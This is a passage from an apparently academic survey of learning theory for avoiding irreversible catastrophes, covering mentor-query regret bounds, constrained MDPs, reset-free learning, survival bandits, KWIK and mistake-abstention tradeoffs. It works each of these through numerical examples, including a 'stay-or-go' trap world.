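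R_T = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

The regret R_T must be subconstant, meaning its worst-case expected value goes to zero as T grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks must also go to zero.

The total risk can fall as T grows because T is the planned length of the run. A designer who plans a longer run builds an agent that is more careful from the first step, as with Kosoy's policies, which are tuned to their horizon. For a fixed agent, each extra step can only add to the total risk.

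Both products use the agent's own inputs, so the comparator starts from wherever the agent has ended up. Own-path regret does the same, and so it doesn't count the reward an agent loses by being in a trap. Here, entering a trap still counts, because a product that has been multiplied by 0 stays at 0. If going in world B counts as a catastrophe, an agent that goes has a regret of 1 against a mentor who stays, and nothing it does later changes this.

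The agent never observes the payoffs. In reality one sees whether a catastrophe has happened, not how likely it was.

Low regret is little evidence that an agent is safe if its mentor is dangerous. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per step has a 0.005% chance of surviving a million steps, so even a reckless agent's regret cannot exceed 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is nearly always safe. Their later paper compares the logarithms of the two products instead. An agent half as likely to survive as its mentor then has a regret of 0.69, whether the mentor's chance is 90% or 0.005%. This method requires assuming that no payoff is exactly zero.

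### Carrying an answer over to a similar case

An agent in the real world rarely sees the same input twice, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works between similar inputs, which they call local generalisation. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the change in safety if the agent, faced with x, does what the mentor would do in x′. If L = 0.1 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, taking the mentor's action for x′ adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

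Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an encoding that records size as one number, and a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent must be able to measure how far a new input is from the ones it has asked about, but it doesn't need the encoding or L. Measuring that distance is still a demanding requirement, because it amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

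### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Even with local generalisation, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that any such agent's worst-case regret goes to 1, even if the inputs are uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of the two actions is safe throughout. The other action is harmless at the section's edges and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk reaches L/(2f), the most that local generalisation allows. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next, and an answer in one section gives no information about any other.

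The number of sections, f, has to lie between the number of queries and T. With too few sections, the agent could ask in every one. With as many sections as steps, each wrong action would do so little harm that an agent that was always wrong would still survive with probability at least e^(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1. The proof sets f to about the square root of the product of T and the number of queries.

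With L = 1, a million steps and 10,000 queries, there are 100,000 sections. At least 90,000 of them never receive a query, and in those the agent is wrong half the time. Its chance of survival is about 32%. If the number of queries grows like T^(2/3), then at 10¹² steps the agent asks 100 million times and its chance of survival is about 4 in a million. The mentor is certain to survive in both cases.

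### Mostly follow a good predictor, and ask when the case is new

The construction needs mentors whose choices follow no pattern at all. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn, Plaut and colleagues have an algorithm with subconstant regret. It combines two rules:

1. **Predict the mentor.** Keep a weight for each candidate policy and follow one drawn at random according to the weights. On each step, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, and then lower the weights of the policies that would have chosen differently. This is a version of a standard method called Hedge.
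2. **Check for familiarity.** Before acting, look for an earlier query, within a set distance, where the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none, ask.

The first rule limits how often the agent is wrong, and the second limits the damage from each error. Multiplying the two limits gives the bound on regret. For n-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

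Suppose n = 1, L = 1 and T is a million. The agent asks at random on 10% of steps, and treats an input as familiar if it lies within 0.0001 of a suitable earlier one. For the simplest classes, the proof gives a bound of about 2,960 errors, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total risk is at most 0.30, which isn't reassuring. At 10¹² steps the bound falls to 0.006, and the agent asks at random on 1% of steps. With ten dimensions the rate is T^(−1/21), which takes 10⁴² steps to reach 0.01, even before including the constants.

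The later paper gives a regret of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) with the query rate from the previous section, and its reductions also extend the result to reward. The agent makes fewer queries than in the earlier result but accepts more risk. For n = 1 and a million steps, the leading terms are 0.03 for regret and 32,000 for queries, compared with 0.01 and 100,000 for the earlier result.

### Which mentors are simple enough

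The algorithm works if the class of possible mentor policies has a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when the learner sees the right answer after every prediction and some policy in the class is always right.

Many simple classes fail this test. Suppose the mentor takes one action below some cut-off between 0 and 1 and the other action above it. An adversary can repeatedly choose the midpoint of the range where the cut-off may still lie and declare the learner wrong each time. The range halves but never becomes empty, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

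For such classes, Plaut and colleagues use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. For cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off gives the upper answer to the smaller of two inputs and the lower answer to the larger. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are smoothed, meaning that the adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input instead of the input itself, and no region may receive more than 1/σ times its share of the space. With σ = 0.1, an interval of length 0.001 gets a probability of at most 1%, so the adversary can't keep placing inputs very close to the cut-off.

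In one dimension, another algorithm handles cut-offs even if the adversary chooses every input exactly. It divides the line into buckets of width 1/g, asks the mentor once in each bucket and reuses the answer there. After using a bucket T/g times, it splits the bucket in half and asks again where necessary. If the mentor's action changes at most once along the line, the regret is at most 4LT/g². For inputs between 0 and 1, a million steps and g = T^(3/4), this bound is 0.004L, and the algorithm makes at most 158,000 queries. Against the same adversary, a standard online learner can't keep its number of mistakes sublinear in T. This algorithm may also make many mistakes, but they happen close to the cut-off, where local generalisation makes them nearly harmless.

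Without local generalisation, a low VC dimension doesn't help the agent avoid catastrophe. Suppose the mentor takes action 1 in one hidden section out of 100,000 and action 0 everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. Of a million random inputs, about ten fall in the hidden section, but an agent with 10,000 queries has at least a 90% chance of never asking there. If it always takes action 0 in sections where it hasn't asked, it almost certainly dies in the hidden one. If it tries action 1 in one of those sections, it almost certainly picks the wrong one and dies there.

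### Sums and averages of risk

The same algorithms also keep the ordinary additive regret subconstant. If the agent is never safer than its mentor on any step, the difference between the two products is at most the difference between the two sums. This is because the sum includes every step's risk in full, while the product includes it only if no catastrophe has happened earlier. For example, the risks of ten steps with a 1% risk each add up to 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. Plaut and colleagues interpret the additive version as the total amount of irreversible damage, which suits harms that can happen more than once.

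A total that goes to zero is therefore a good guarantee in either form, but a small average can be misleading. Barman and co-authors had earlier bounded regret for the geometric mean of the payoffs, which is the T-th root of their product. With a risk of 0.001 per step, the geometric mean is 0.999, only 0.001 short of perfect, yet the agent is almost certain to be ruined within a million steps. Plaut and colleagues point out that such a bound sends the average chance of catastrophe to zero but not the total.

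### Keeping reward and safety cost apart

The product objective ignores reward. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each action brings a reward and a safety cost, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most a threshold τ. Regret measures how far the agent's expected reward falls short of that of the best policy within the threshold, and a separate score, the violation, measures how far the expected cost of the agent's policies exceeds τ.

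Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, introduced OptPess-LP, an algorithm that with high probability has no constraint violation and still has regret of order √K over K episodes. Earlier algorithms had kept both regret and violation to order √K. OptPess-LP starts with a policy known to be strictly safe, with an expected cost c⁰ below the threshold τ. Once it has enough data, it considers only policies that would meet the threshold even under a pessimistic estimate of their cost, and follows the one with the best optimistic estimate of reward.

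For episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the leading term of the regret bound is

H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c⁰)

so the agent learns more slowly when its safe policy leaves little slack.

A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues keeps the total violation below a constant if the agent knows the cost c⁰ of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. Their definition of total violation lets a cautious episode offset a dangerous one, so with a threshold of 0.1, an agent that alternates between costs of 0.2 and 0 has zero total violation over any even number of episodes.

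Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prevent this kind of cancellation by adding up only the excesses, since avoiding one collision doesn't repair an earlier crash. Their setting also lets rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. The newest of these results, *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026), applies the threshold at every step, so a safe step can't offset a dangerous one within the same episode either.

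| Result | What the agent knows about safe policies | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first algorithm | a strictly safe policy | none | √K |
| Liu and colleagues, second algorithm | the cost of a strictly safe policy | constant, with cancellation | √K |
| Stradi and colleagues, first algorithm | that a safe policy exists | √K | √K |
| Stradi and colleagues, second algorithm | a strictly safe policy and its costs | none | √K |
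| Stradi and colleagues, third algorithm | that a strictly safe policy exists | constant | √K |
| Zuo and colleagues | that a safe policy exists | √K, counted at every step | at most √K |

The entries show only how the bounds grow with K, and the constants can be large. The constant for Stradi and colleagues' third algorithm contains 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the largest slack that any policy achieves, so a slack of 0.1 contributes a factor of 10,000.

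Other recent results improve one score but worsen another. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps violation without cancellation nearly constant by adding a safety margin that shrinks over time. Its regret bound grows like K^(5/6). For a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000, while √K is 1,000. Liu (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, counts the episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best. If small violations are acceptable, the number is about SAH³/ε², as in an unconstrained problem. Finding a policy with no violation takes about H²/ζ² times as many episodes, where ζ again measures slack. For H = 10 and ζ = 0.5, that is 400 times as many. The no-violation guarantee covers only the policy the algorithm returns, not every policy it tries while learning.

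### What "no violation" takes for granted

Plaut and colleagues object that Liu and Stradi and their co-authors assume a known safe policy, regular resets and observable safety costs. The objection is slightly too strong about the safe policy, since three of the two groups' five algorithms do not need one, although they incur some violations. All five algorithms make the other two assumptions, which matter more when the harm is permanent.

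Suppose stay-or-go resets at the start of each episode, so the agent is again free to stay or go. The agent can go in the first episode, find out which world it is in, and behave perfectly from then on. In world B, it suffers one catastrophe in a million episodes, which is an excellent score by any measure in the table that allows a constant violation. Without resets, the same agent spends all million episodes in the trap.

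Observable costs raise a similar difficulty. The algorithms estimate an action's cost from repeated noisy samples, but an agent cannot sample a fatal cost more than once.

An agent with zero violation can still cause a catastrophe, because the constraint limits only the expected cost. Costs can't be negative, so a strictly safe policy exists only if τ is above zero. If the cost of an episode is its probability of catastrophe and τ is 0.001, an agent can complete a million episodes with zero violation and have only about an e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Keeping the total risk over K episodes below 1% would require setting τ to 0.01/K. The slack τ − c⁰ is then also at most 0.01/K, and the bound of Liu and colleagues exceeds the largest possible regret. Small slack is a problem for other algorithms too. Stradi and colleagues prove that an algorithm whose violation grows more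 slowly than √K in one problem must have regret of order √K/ρ in another, where ρ is the slack.

The paper's safe algorithm shows that its constraint limits only the average cost. The algorithm chooses at random between a known safe policy, such as doing nothing, and a policy it hasn't yet verified. Suppose each episode has ten steps, the cost is at most 1 per step, the threshold on expected cost is 1, and the safe policy has zero cost. In the first episode, the algorithm runs the unverified policy with probability 10%. Even if that policy incurs the maximum cost of 10, the expected cost is 1, so the constraint holds. This is a sensible way to ration a budget or limit wear on a machine. But if a cost of 10 represents a wrecked car, the rule allows a 10% chance of wrecking it in the first episode.

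An agent without a known safe policy can be expected to do some harm. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a limit on cumulative violation is unsuitable where a single violation can cause substantial problems. With ten states, two actions and a million ten-step episodes, Zuo and colleagues' bound on violation is about 65,000 over the ten million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. If unsafe actions exceed the threshold by a clear margin, violations grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes.

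Their definition of safety does account for one feature of traps, which is that a step harmless in itself can make later harm unavoidable. It rules out such steps by counting an action as safe only if its cost is within the threshold and every state it may lead to also has a safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) instead assumes that every state has a safe action, so its model has no such steps.

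### When nobody starts the next episode

*Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (Nguyen and Cheng, 2023) counts resets separately from regret. Each episode begins where the last one ended, unless the agent has reached a state from which a person must reset it. Both regret and the number of resets are of order √K. Every bad state that the agent can't leave counts as a reset state, so the agent can't achieve low regret by staying in one, as it could under own-path regret.

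For this, they assume that every episode starts in a state from which some policy avoids a reset. Assuming it only for the first episode's starting state isn't enough. In their counterexample, a wrong first action causes a reset, which puts the agent in a state where every action leads to another reset. Any algorithm then has a fixed chance of needing a number of resets proportional to K. The criterion suits a robot that falls over while learning to walk, but not a catastrophe in the sense of Plaut and colleagues, where nobody can perform even the first reset.

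In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study a player who has a small budget, chooses among slot machines, wins or loses up to 1 per round, and must stop for good when the budget runs out. Their main example is a medical trial that has to end if patients do too badly. They separate the regret of a player who survives from the probability of ruin, and prove that no policy keeps the combined regret sublinear in every case.

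A player who knows the best machine can still be ruined. If each play of that machine wins 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 1, a player who starts with a budget of 5 and plays only that machine is eventually ruined with probability (2/3)⁵, or 13%. Exploring worse machines early makes ruin more likely, so a good player has to start with whatever looks good and explore later, once the budget can cover the losses. Riou and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of ruin and policies that match it. They then settle for a policy that no other policy can beat in one problem without doing worse in another.

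### Is the safest agent one that does nothing?

In stay-or-go, staying gets a perfect score in both worlds under a pure count of catastrophes. Unlike worst-case regret, the count distinguishes the agent that tosses a coin from the agent that waits 69 steps, which is twice as likely to enter the trap in B. The count also isn't discounted, so an agent that goes after 10,000 steps scores as badly as one that goes at once. But it leaves out reward lost in G. An agent that stays there for a million steps gives up 500,000 units of reward and still gets a perfect score, even if there is excellent evidence that the world is G.

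One reply is to compare the agent with a mentor who does useful work. Plaut and colleagues use this comparison to extend their guarantee to reward but, as the previous section explained, it works only because the agent must be nearly as safe as the mentor under every definition of catastrophe that the model allows.

Constrained problems instead keep reward as a second score. The best safe policy goes at once in G, where going is safe, and stays in B, so an agent that stays in G has linear regret. Without resets or evidence, no agent can avoid both the catastrophe in B and linear regret in G, so scoring the two separately doesn't remove the original difficulty. It does let a designer limit the chance of catastrophe and maximize reward within that limit. With a limit of 1%, an agent that doesn't know whether it is in G or B may go with probability 1%, and in G it collects 1% of the extra reward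 on average.

The limit sacrifices much less reward if the agent can learn while it stays. In the example from the section on Bayesian regret, a coloured light is more often green in G and more often red in B. The agent can keep its chance of ever entering the trap below 1% by staying until greens outnumber reds by five. In G, this loses an average of 5 units of reward. Keeping the chance below one in a million requires a lead of thirteen and loses an average of 13 units. Making the limit 10,000 times stricter therefore increases the loss by 8 units over the agent's whole life. The objection that the limit makes the agent too cautious is therefore strongest when the agent learns nothing by staying.

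Real agents often get evidence from mishaps that fall short of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after a serious but nonfatal case of food poisoning. Their model can't represent this because its agent learns only from the mentor's answers, but they suggest that an agent without a mentor could learn caution from such mishaps.

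## Mistakes and abstentions counted separately in online prediction

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee against catastrophe builds on an older result that a learner can predict a mentor's choices with few errors. The theory behind that result has no payoffs or discounting, only right and wrong answers. This makes it easier to see how often a learner must decline to answer in order to make fewer mistakes, or none at all.

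In online prediction, an input arrives, the learner answers yes or no, and then it sees the correct answer. An adversary may choose the inputs. The learner starts with a list of n hypotheses, which are rules that give an answer for every input, and one of them is right on every input. A mistake bound is a limit on the number of wrong answers the learner gives, however long the run lasts.

### Ten mistakes or 1,023 abstentions

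The halving algorithm predicts by majority vote among the hypotheses that have made no errors so far. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of those hypotheses were wrong, and the algorithm discards them. If it starts with n hypotheses, at most n/2ᴹ survive after M mistakes. The true hypothesis always survives, so n/2ᴹ is at least 1 and M is at most log₂ n. With 1,024 hypotheses, the algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes, however long it runs.

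*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a stricter model called KWIK. The learner may say "I don't know" up to a fixed number of times, and it is shown the correct answer after each one. If it ever gives a wrong answer, the whole run counts as a failure.

The simplest KWIK method answers only when all remaining hypotheses agree. The true hypothesis is among them, so the answer must be right. If they disagree, the learner abstains, learns the correct answer and discards at least one hypothesis. Starting with n hypotheses, it can abstain at most n − 1 times before only one is left. For n = 1,024, that is at most 1,023 abstentions, compared with at most 10 mistakes for the halving algorithm.

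*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives an example where the gap is even wider. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 inputs has the answer "yes". A learner that says "no" until it is wrong makes only one mistake. A KWIK learner can't rule out that the next unfamiliar input is the exception, so it may have to abstain 1,023 times.

Other cases require fewer abstentions. Li and colleagues describe a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. Ten patrons can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles. The learner therefore abstains on at most 89 evenings before it can predict all the others.

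If observations are noisy, no finite number of them gives certainty, so the KWIK definition allows a small probability δ of failure over the whole run. To estimate a coin's chance of landing heads to within 0.05, 1,060 abstentions are enough for δ = 1%, and 2,902 are enough for δ = one in a million. A cautious designer can therefore make failure 10,000 times less likely with fewer than three times as many abstentions.

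### Ignorance as a reason to explore

Li and colleagues designed KWIK for reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect which inputs it sees next. KWIK guarantees apply in this setting because they hold for any sequence of inputs.

In their example, an agent repeatedly crosses a small network by one of three paths. The cost of each stretch depends on three known features, with weights the agent doesn't know. The best path costs 12 and the middle one 13. If the agent tries the middle path first and fits a natural set of weights to what it has seen, it estimates that the best path costs 14 and keeps taking the middle one forever.

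A KWIK learner instead works out which costs its data determine, even when the weights are still unknown. It finds that one stretch of the best path has an unknown cost, provisionally assumes that this cost is zero, and takes the path to find out. Each such trip supplies an independent fact about the weights, so the agent takes a wrong path at most three times. R-Max, a standard exploration algorithm, similarly encourages the agent to visit the parts of its world that it can't yet predict.

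This optimism is dangerous near a trap. In stay-or-go, such an agent would correctly report that it doesn't know what going does, and then, as TUCRL would, assume the best and go. Its predictions would never have been wrong, but the KWIK guarantee covers only the predictions, not how a planner uses them.

### What the first permitted mistake saves

Sayedi and colleagues asked how many abstentions a learner can avoid if it may make up to k mistakes. With k = 1 and 1,024 hypotheses, the learner counts the surviving hypotheses in the minority on each input. If there are fewer than 32 (the square root of 1,024), it gives the majority's answer, and otherwise it abstains.

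Every abstention now removes at least 32 hypotheses, so there can be at most 32 of them. If the learner answers and is wrong, only the minority survives. That leaves fewer than 32 hypotheses, and the learner can finish with the KWIK method at a cost of fewer than 32 further abstentions. One permitted mistake has reduced the total from 1,023 to below 64. For k mistakes, the same idea gives a limit of

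(k + 1) · n^(1/(k+1))

abstentions.

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, where a permitted mistake is like a spare egg. Someone with only one egg has to go up one floor at a time. A second egg lets them skip floors until the first one breaks and then search the gap with the other, which takes about 45 drops for 1,024 floors.

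*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) extends the Littlestone dimension, which counts only forced mistakes, to count abstentions as well. For any class of hypotheses, the extended dimension is the exact total of mistakes and abstentions that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that guarantees at most k mistakes.

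Before each answer, the optimal learner calculates how many more mistakes and abstentions could follow if it said yes and was wrong, said no and was wrong, or abstained. A wrong answer would leave it with one fewer permitted mistake. It then chooses the option with the smallest number.

Suppose that the right answer switches at one of 1,024 possible cut-offs:

| Mistakes allowed | Sayedi and colleagues' limit on abstentions | Exact worst case, mistakes plus abstentions |
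|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 5 | 19 | 10 |

Allowing a single mistake gives nearly all of the reduction in abstentions, but an agent that can't risk even one mistake gets none of it.

Whether to forbid mistakes depends on how much worse a mistake is than an abstention. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case where a mistake carries an infinite loss and an abstention a finite one. If a mistake instead counts as much as c abstentions, the table shows that a learner that allows itself one mistake has a total loss of at most c + 43, compared with 1,023 for a learner that allows none. Forbidding mistakes therefore gives the better guarantee only if a mistake is more than 980 times as bad as an abstention, which is true of a fatal crash but not of a misfiled email.

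For some infinite classes, a learner can't avoid all mistakes by abstaining a finite number of times. Suppose the learner knows that every input in an infinite set has the same known answer, except possibly one. If it is allowed one mistake, it never has to abstain, but if it is allowed none, an adversary can make it abstain forever.

### When only the risky answer reveals the truth

A mistake bound counts all errors equally, but in practice one kind is often much worse. An algorithm by Sayedi and colleagues happens to avoid one kind completely. Suppose a kitchen has 20 ingredients, and a dish makes a patient ill if it contains any of an unknown set of them. The algorithm never calls a harmful dish safe, because it predicts "safe" only if all the dish's ingredients are known to be safe. If exactly one ingredient is in doubt, it abstains, and if two or more are in doubt, it predicts "harmful".

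Each time the algorithm wrongly predicts "harmful", it clears at least two ingredients, so it makes at most 10 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it abstains at most 20 − 2M times. All of its mistakes are false alarms, so it never serves a harmful dish. This seems ideal for an agent near a trap, except that the algorithm can learn from its false alarms only because the model reveals the truth whatever the algorithm predicts. A real cook who throws away a dish that seems harmful never finds out whether it was fine.

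In apple tasting, the learner doesn't get that help. It sees a series of apples and decides whether to taste or discard each one. It loses a point for tasting a rotten apple or discarding a good one, and it finds out which kind an apple was only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter whose user never checks the spam folder. Another of their examples is a court that refuses to release a prisoner because it predicts another crime, and so never finds out whether the prediction was right.

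Suppose only one variety of apple is good. With full feedback, a learner that assumes every apple is rotten makes one mistake and then knows the variety. In apple tasting, the learner gets feedback only on apples it tastes, so the same learner would discard every apple and never find the good variety unless it sometimes tasted one it expected to be rotten. If it does so with probability p, it wastes up to pT tastes over T apples and misses about 1/p good ones before it finds the right variety. The total, pT + 1/p, is smallest when p = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T, or about 2,000 mistakes for a million apples, compared with one under full feedback.

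Helmbold and colleagues, who introduced the problem, proved a general bound of M₊ + 2√(T·M₋), where M₊ and M₋ are limits on how often the learner would wrongly taste and wrongly discard, respectively, if it had full feedback. Raman and colleagues show that, when some hypothesis on the list is always right, the expected number of mistakes either stays constant, grows like √T, or grows like T.

Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order in which it considers the n apples, much as a company chooses which applicants to interview. If apples are good only above some unknown degree of ripeness, the learner can start with the ripest, work down and stop at the first bad one, making at most one mistake. An adversary who chose the order could force a number of mistakes proportional to n.

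Choosing the order doesn't always help. When only one variety is good, their theorem still gives a rate of about √n. They find four possible rates overall, because some classes have rates between a constant and log n.

In all of these results, eating a bad apple loses the learner one point. If a bad apple is deadly, even the learner that starts with the ripest dies, because its one mistake is eating a bad apple. Stay-or-go has the same structure, since the learner can only find out whether going was safe by going.

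### Unfamiliar inputs from an adversary

Abstaining can also protect a learner from inputs unlike those it was built for. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a stream of "clean" inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. An adversary may insert any number of other inputs. The learner can't tell which ones were inserted, but it always receives the correct answer afterwards. Mistakes count on every input, while abstentions count only on clean ones. Their examples include a doctor who sees symptoms outside their expertise and a self-driving car that hands control to its driver in strange weather.

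For cut-offs on a line, the cautious KWIK method abstains only between the nearest earlier input on each side of the cut-off, so it makes no mistakes. Among the first m clean inputs, at most two are the nearest to the cut-off on their side, and each input is equally likely to have arrived last. The chance that the learner abstains on the m-th clean input is therefore at most about 2/m. Over a million steps, this adds up to an expected total of at most roughly 28 wrongful abstentions, no matter how many inputs the adversary inserts.

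The method fails for slightly richer classes. Suppose the answer is "yes" inside two separate intervals, and clean inputs rarely fall in the second. Any new input outside the known part of the first interval might belong to the undiscovered second interval, so a learner that answers only when certain keeps abstaining. Goel and colleagues suggest answering "yes" between two known yeses and "no" between two known noes. Each mistake reveals a new boundary. The learner makes at most two mistakes and, over a million steps, wrongly abstains at most about 55 times.

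The general algorithm also answers when a mistake would be very informative. It works for any class with finite VC dimension d. If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, it makes on average at most d² log T mistakes and 6d wrongful abstentions.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved on this in November 2026. They combine the remaining uncertainty into a single number that starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and can't fall below 1. The designer chooses β. The learner answers only if one of the two possible truths would shrink this number by at least a quarter, and it bets on the other. Every mistake therefore shrinks the number by a quarter or more, which gives

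mistakes ≤ d · ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3)

expected wrongful abstentions ≤ 2T/β

For d = 10 and a million steps, setting β = T allows at most 480 mistakes and two wrongful abstentions. The 2023 bounds were about 1,380 mistakes and 60 wrongful abstentions.

No choice of β makes the theorem useful for a learner that must avoid every mistake. Even for d = 1, the theorem guarantees zero mistakes only if β is below 1/3, and its limit on abstentions is then more than six times the number of inputs.

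### When the learner doesn't know what normal looks like

Knowing the clean distribution in advance is a strong assumption, and several results from 2026 show how much it helps. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that without this knowledge, the expected total of mistakes and wrongful abstentions can be of order √T, even for d = 1.

The adversary divides the run into about √T blocks, only one of which is clean, and the learner can't tell which. In each block, about one input in √T has the answer "yes", and the learner can't tell in advance which one. If it predicts "no", it is wrong with a probability of order 1/√T. If it abstains, there is about a 1/√T chance that the block is clean and the abstention counts. Whatever the learner does, the expected number of mistakes and counted abstentions therefore grows by about 1/√T per step, which adds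 up to about √T over the run.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension in this setting, if the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. When the two kinds of error are balanced, both grow roughly like T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues then showed that, for any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can keep mistakes to order T^α and wrongful abstentions to order dT^(1−α), and that this trade-off is the best possible in general.

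Ignoring constants, a learner with d = 1 and a million steps can be tuned for 1,000 errors of each kind, or for 32 mistakes and 32,000 wrongful abstentions. The lower bound shows that, for d = 10, there is a class on which every learner that wrongly abstains on at most 3% of a million steps makes at least 0.31 mistakes in expectation against some adversary. If the learner wrongly abstains on at most 0.1% of steps, the bound rises to nearly ten.

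Adversaries that react to the learner are harder to handle. Edelman and Goel obtained a rate of about T^(2/3) for rules that divide a plane with a straight line. Blanchard and colleagues cover any number of dimensions p, but their bounds include a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T. For p = 2 and a million steps, that term alone is about 16 million, so the bound is useful only for very long runs. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the original model to noisy answers.

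### How much of this survives a trap

If someone reliable answers every "I don't know", a KWIK agent solves the stay-or-go example after at most one abstention, because there are only two hypotheses. Kosoy's agent needed up to 44 queries in the same example because its advisor only demonstrated an action.

An agent acting alone isn't told the correct answer after it abstains. Some newer algorithms appear to work without this feedback. Goel and colleagues note that their learner for a known distribution doesn't need it, and Blanchard and colleagues prove nearly the same trade-off for an unknown distribution without it. But these learners get their information from mistakes. For a known distribution, Blanchard and colleagues' learner discards hypotheses only after a wrong answer.

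A learner that must never be wrong can answer only when all surviving hypotheses agree, so finding out that it was right eliminates none of them. If abstaining also reveals nothing, the learner never eliminates any hypothesis. An agent in stay-or-go that refuses to risk hell and learns nothing by staying is in the same position.

The guarantees also assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. An agent whose only hypothesis is that going leads to heaven needs n − 1 = 0 abstentions, and goes with complete confidence. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt KWIK to cases where the true hypothesis is not on the list. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that an adversary can force a learner that allows no mistakes to abstain any number of times, even if the list contains a single hypothesis and the truth differs from it on at most one input.

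*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) drops the assumption by comparing the learner with rules that may also abstain. Its learner makes about √T mistakes and about √T excess abstentions over T steps. This is a good result for a classifier, but it still permits about 1,000 mistakes over a million steps.

A mistake in these models doesn't damage anything that comes later. As Plaut and colleagues note, the comparison always uses the inputs the learner actually received, so an agent that enters the trap in world B may be counted as making just one mistake, as in Hutter's count.

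A limit of k mistakes is therefore useful only to a learner that can survive k catastrophes. If a single catastrophe is fatal, k must be 0, and the relevant row of the table is the one with 1,023 abstentions. The learner must also be able to tolerate that many abstentions. If each one delays the agent by a step and they come in a row, then with γ = 0.99 only 0.003% of the total discount weight remains afterwards.

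However, only mistakes that can kill need the limit of zero. The algorithm in the kitchen example made up to ten mistakes and never served a harmful dish, because its designers knew in advance which of its two answers was dangerous.

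## Which criteria reward avoiding disaster and which permit it

Most criteria treat all lost reward alike, whereas the kitchen algorithm singles out dangerous mistakes. Whether these criteria discourage disaster therefore depends on details such as where the comparator starts. The table applies each criterion to the stay-or-go example, where staying earns 1/2 per step, and going leads irreversibly to 1 per step in world G or 0 per step in world B. Staying provides no evidence about which world the agent is in, and the agent has help only in the two rows with a mentor.

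| Criterion | Where the comparator starts | What is averaged | Verdict | Stay or go? | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret from the start | learner's start | chance, within the worst world | penalises | hedge, e.g. toss a coin | at least a 50% risk of the trap in B |
| Asymptotic optimality | learner's current history | time (weak form) or nothing (strong form) | demands and permits | go eventually | certain ruin in B |
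| Sublinear own-path regret | learner's current state | time steps | demands and permits | go | certain ruin in B |
| Regret within a recoverable region | learner's start | chance, within the worst world | penalises | stay | 1/2 per step in G |
| Policy regret | learner's start | rounds | penalises | hedge; no policy is sublinear in both worlds | a useful bound has to exclude traps |
| Bayesian regret | learner's start | worlds, weighted by a prior | penalises | go if G is likelier than B | up to a 50% risk of ruin |
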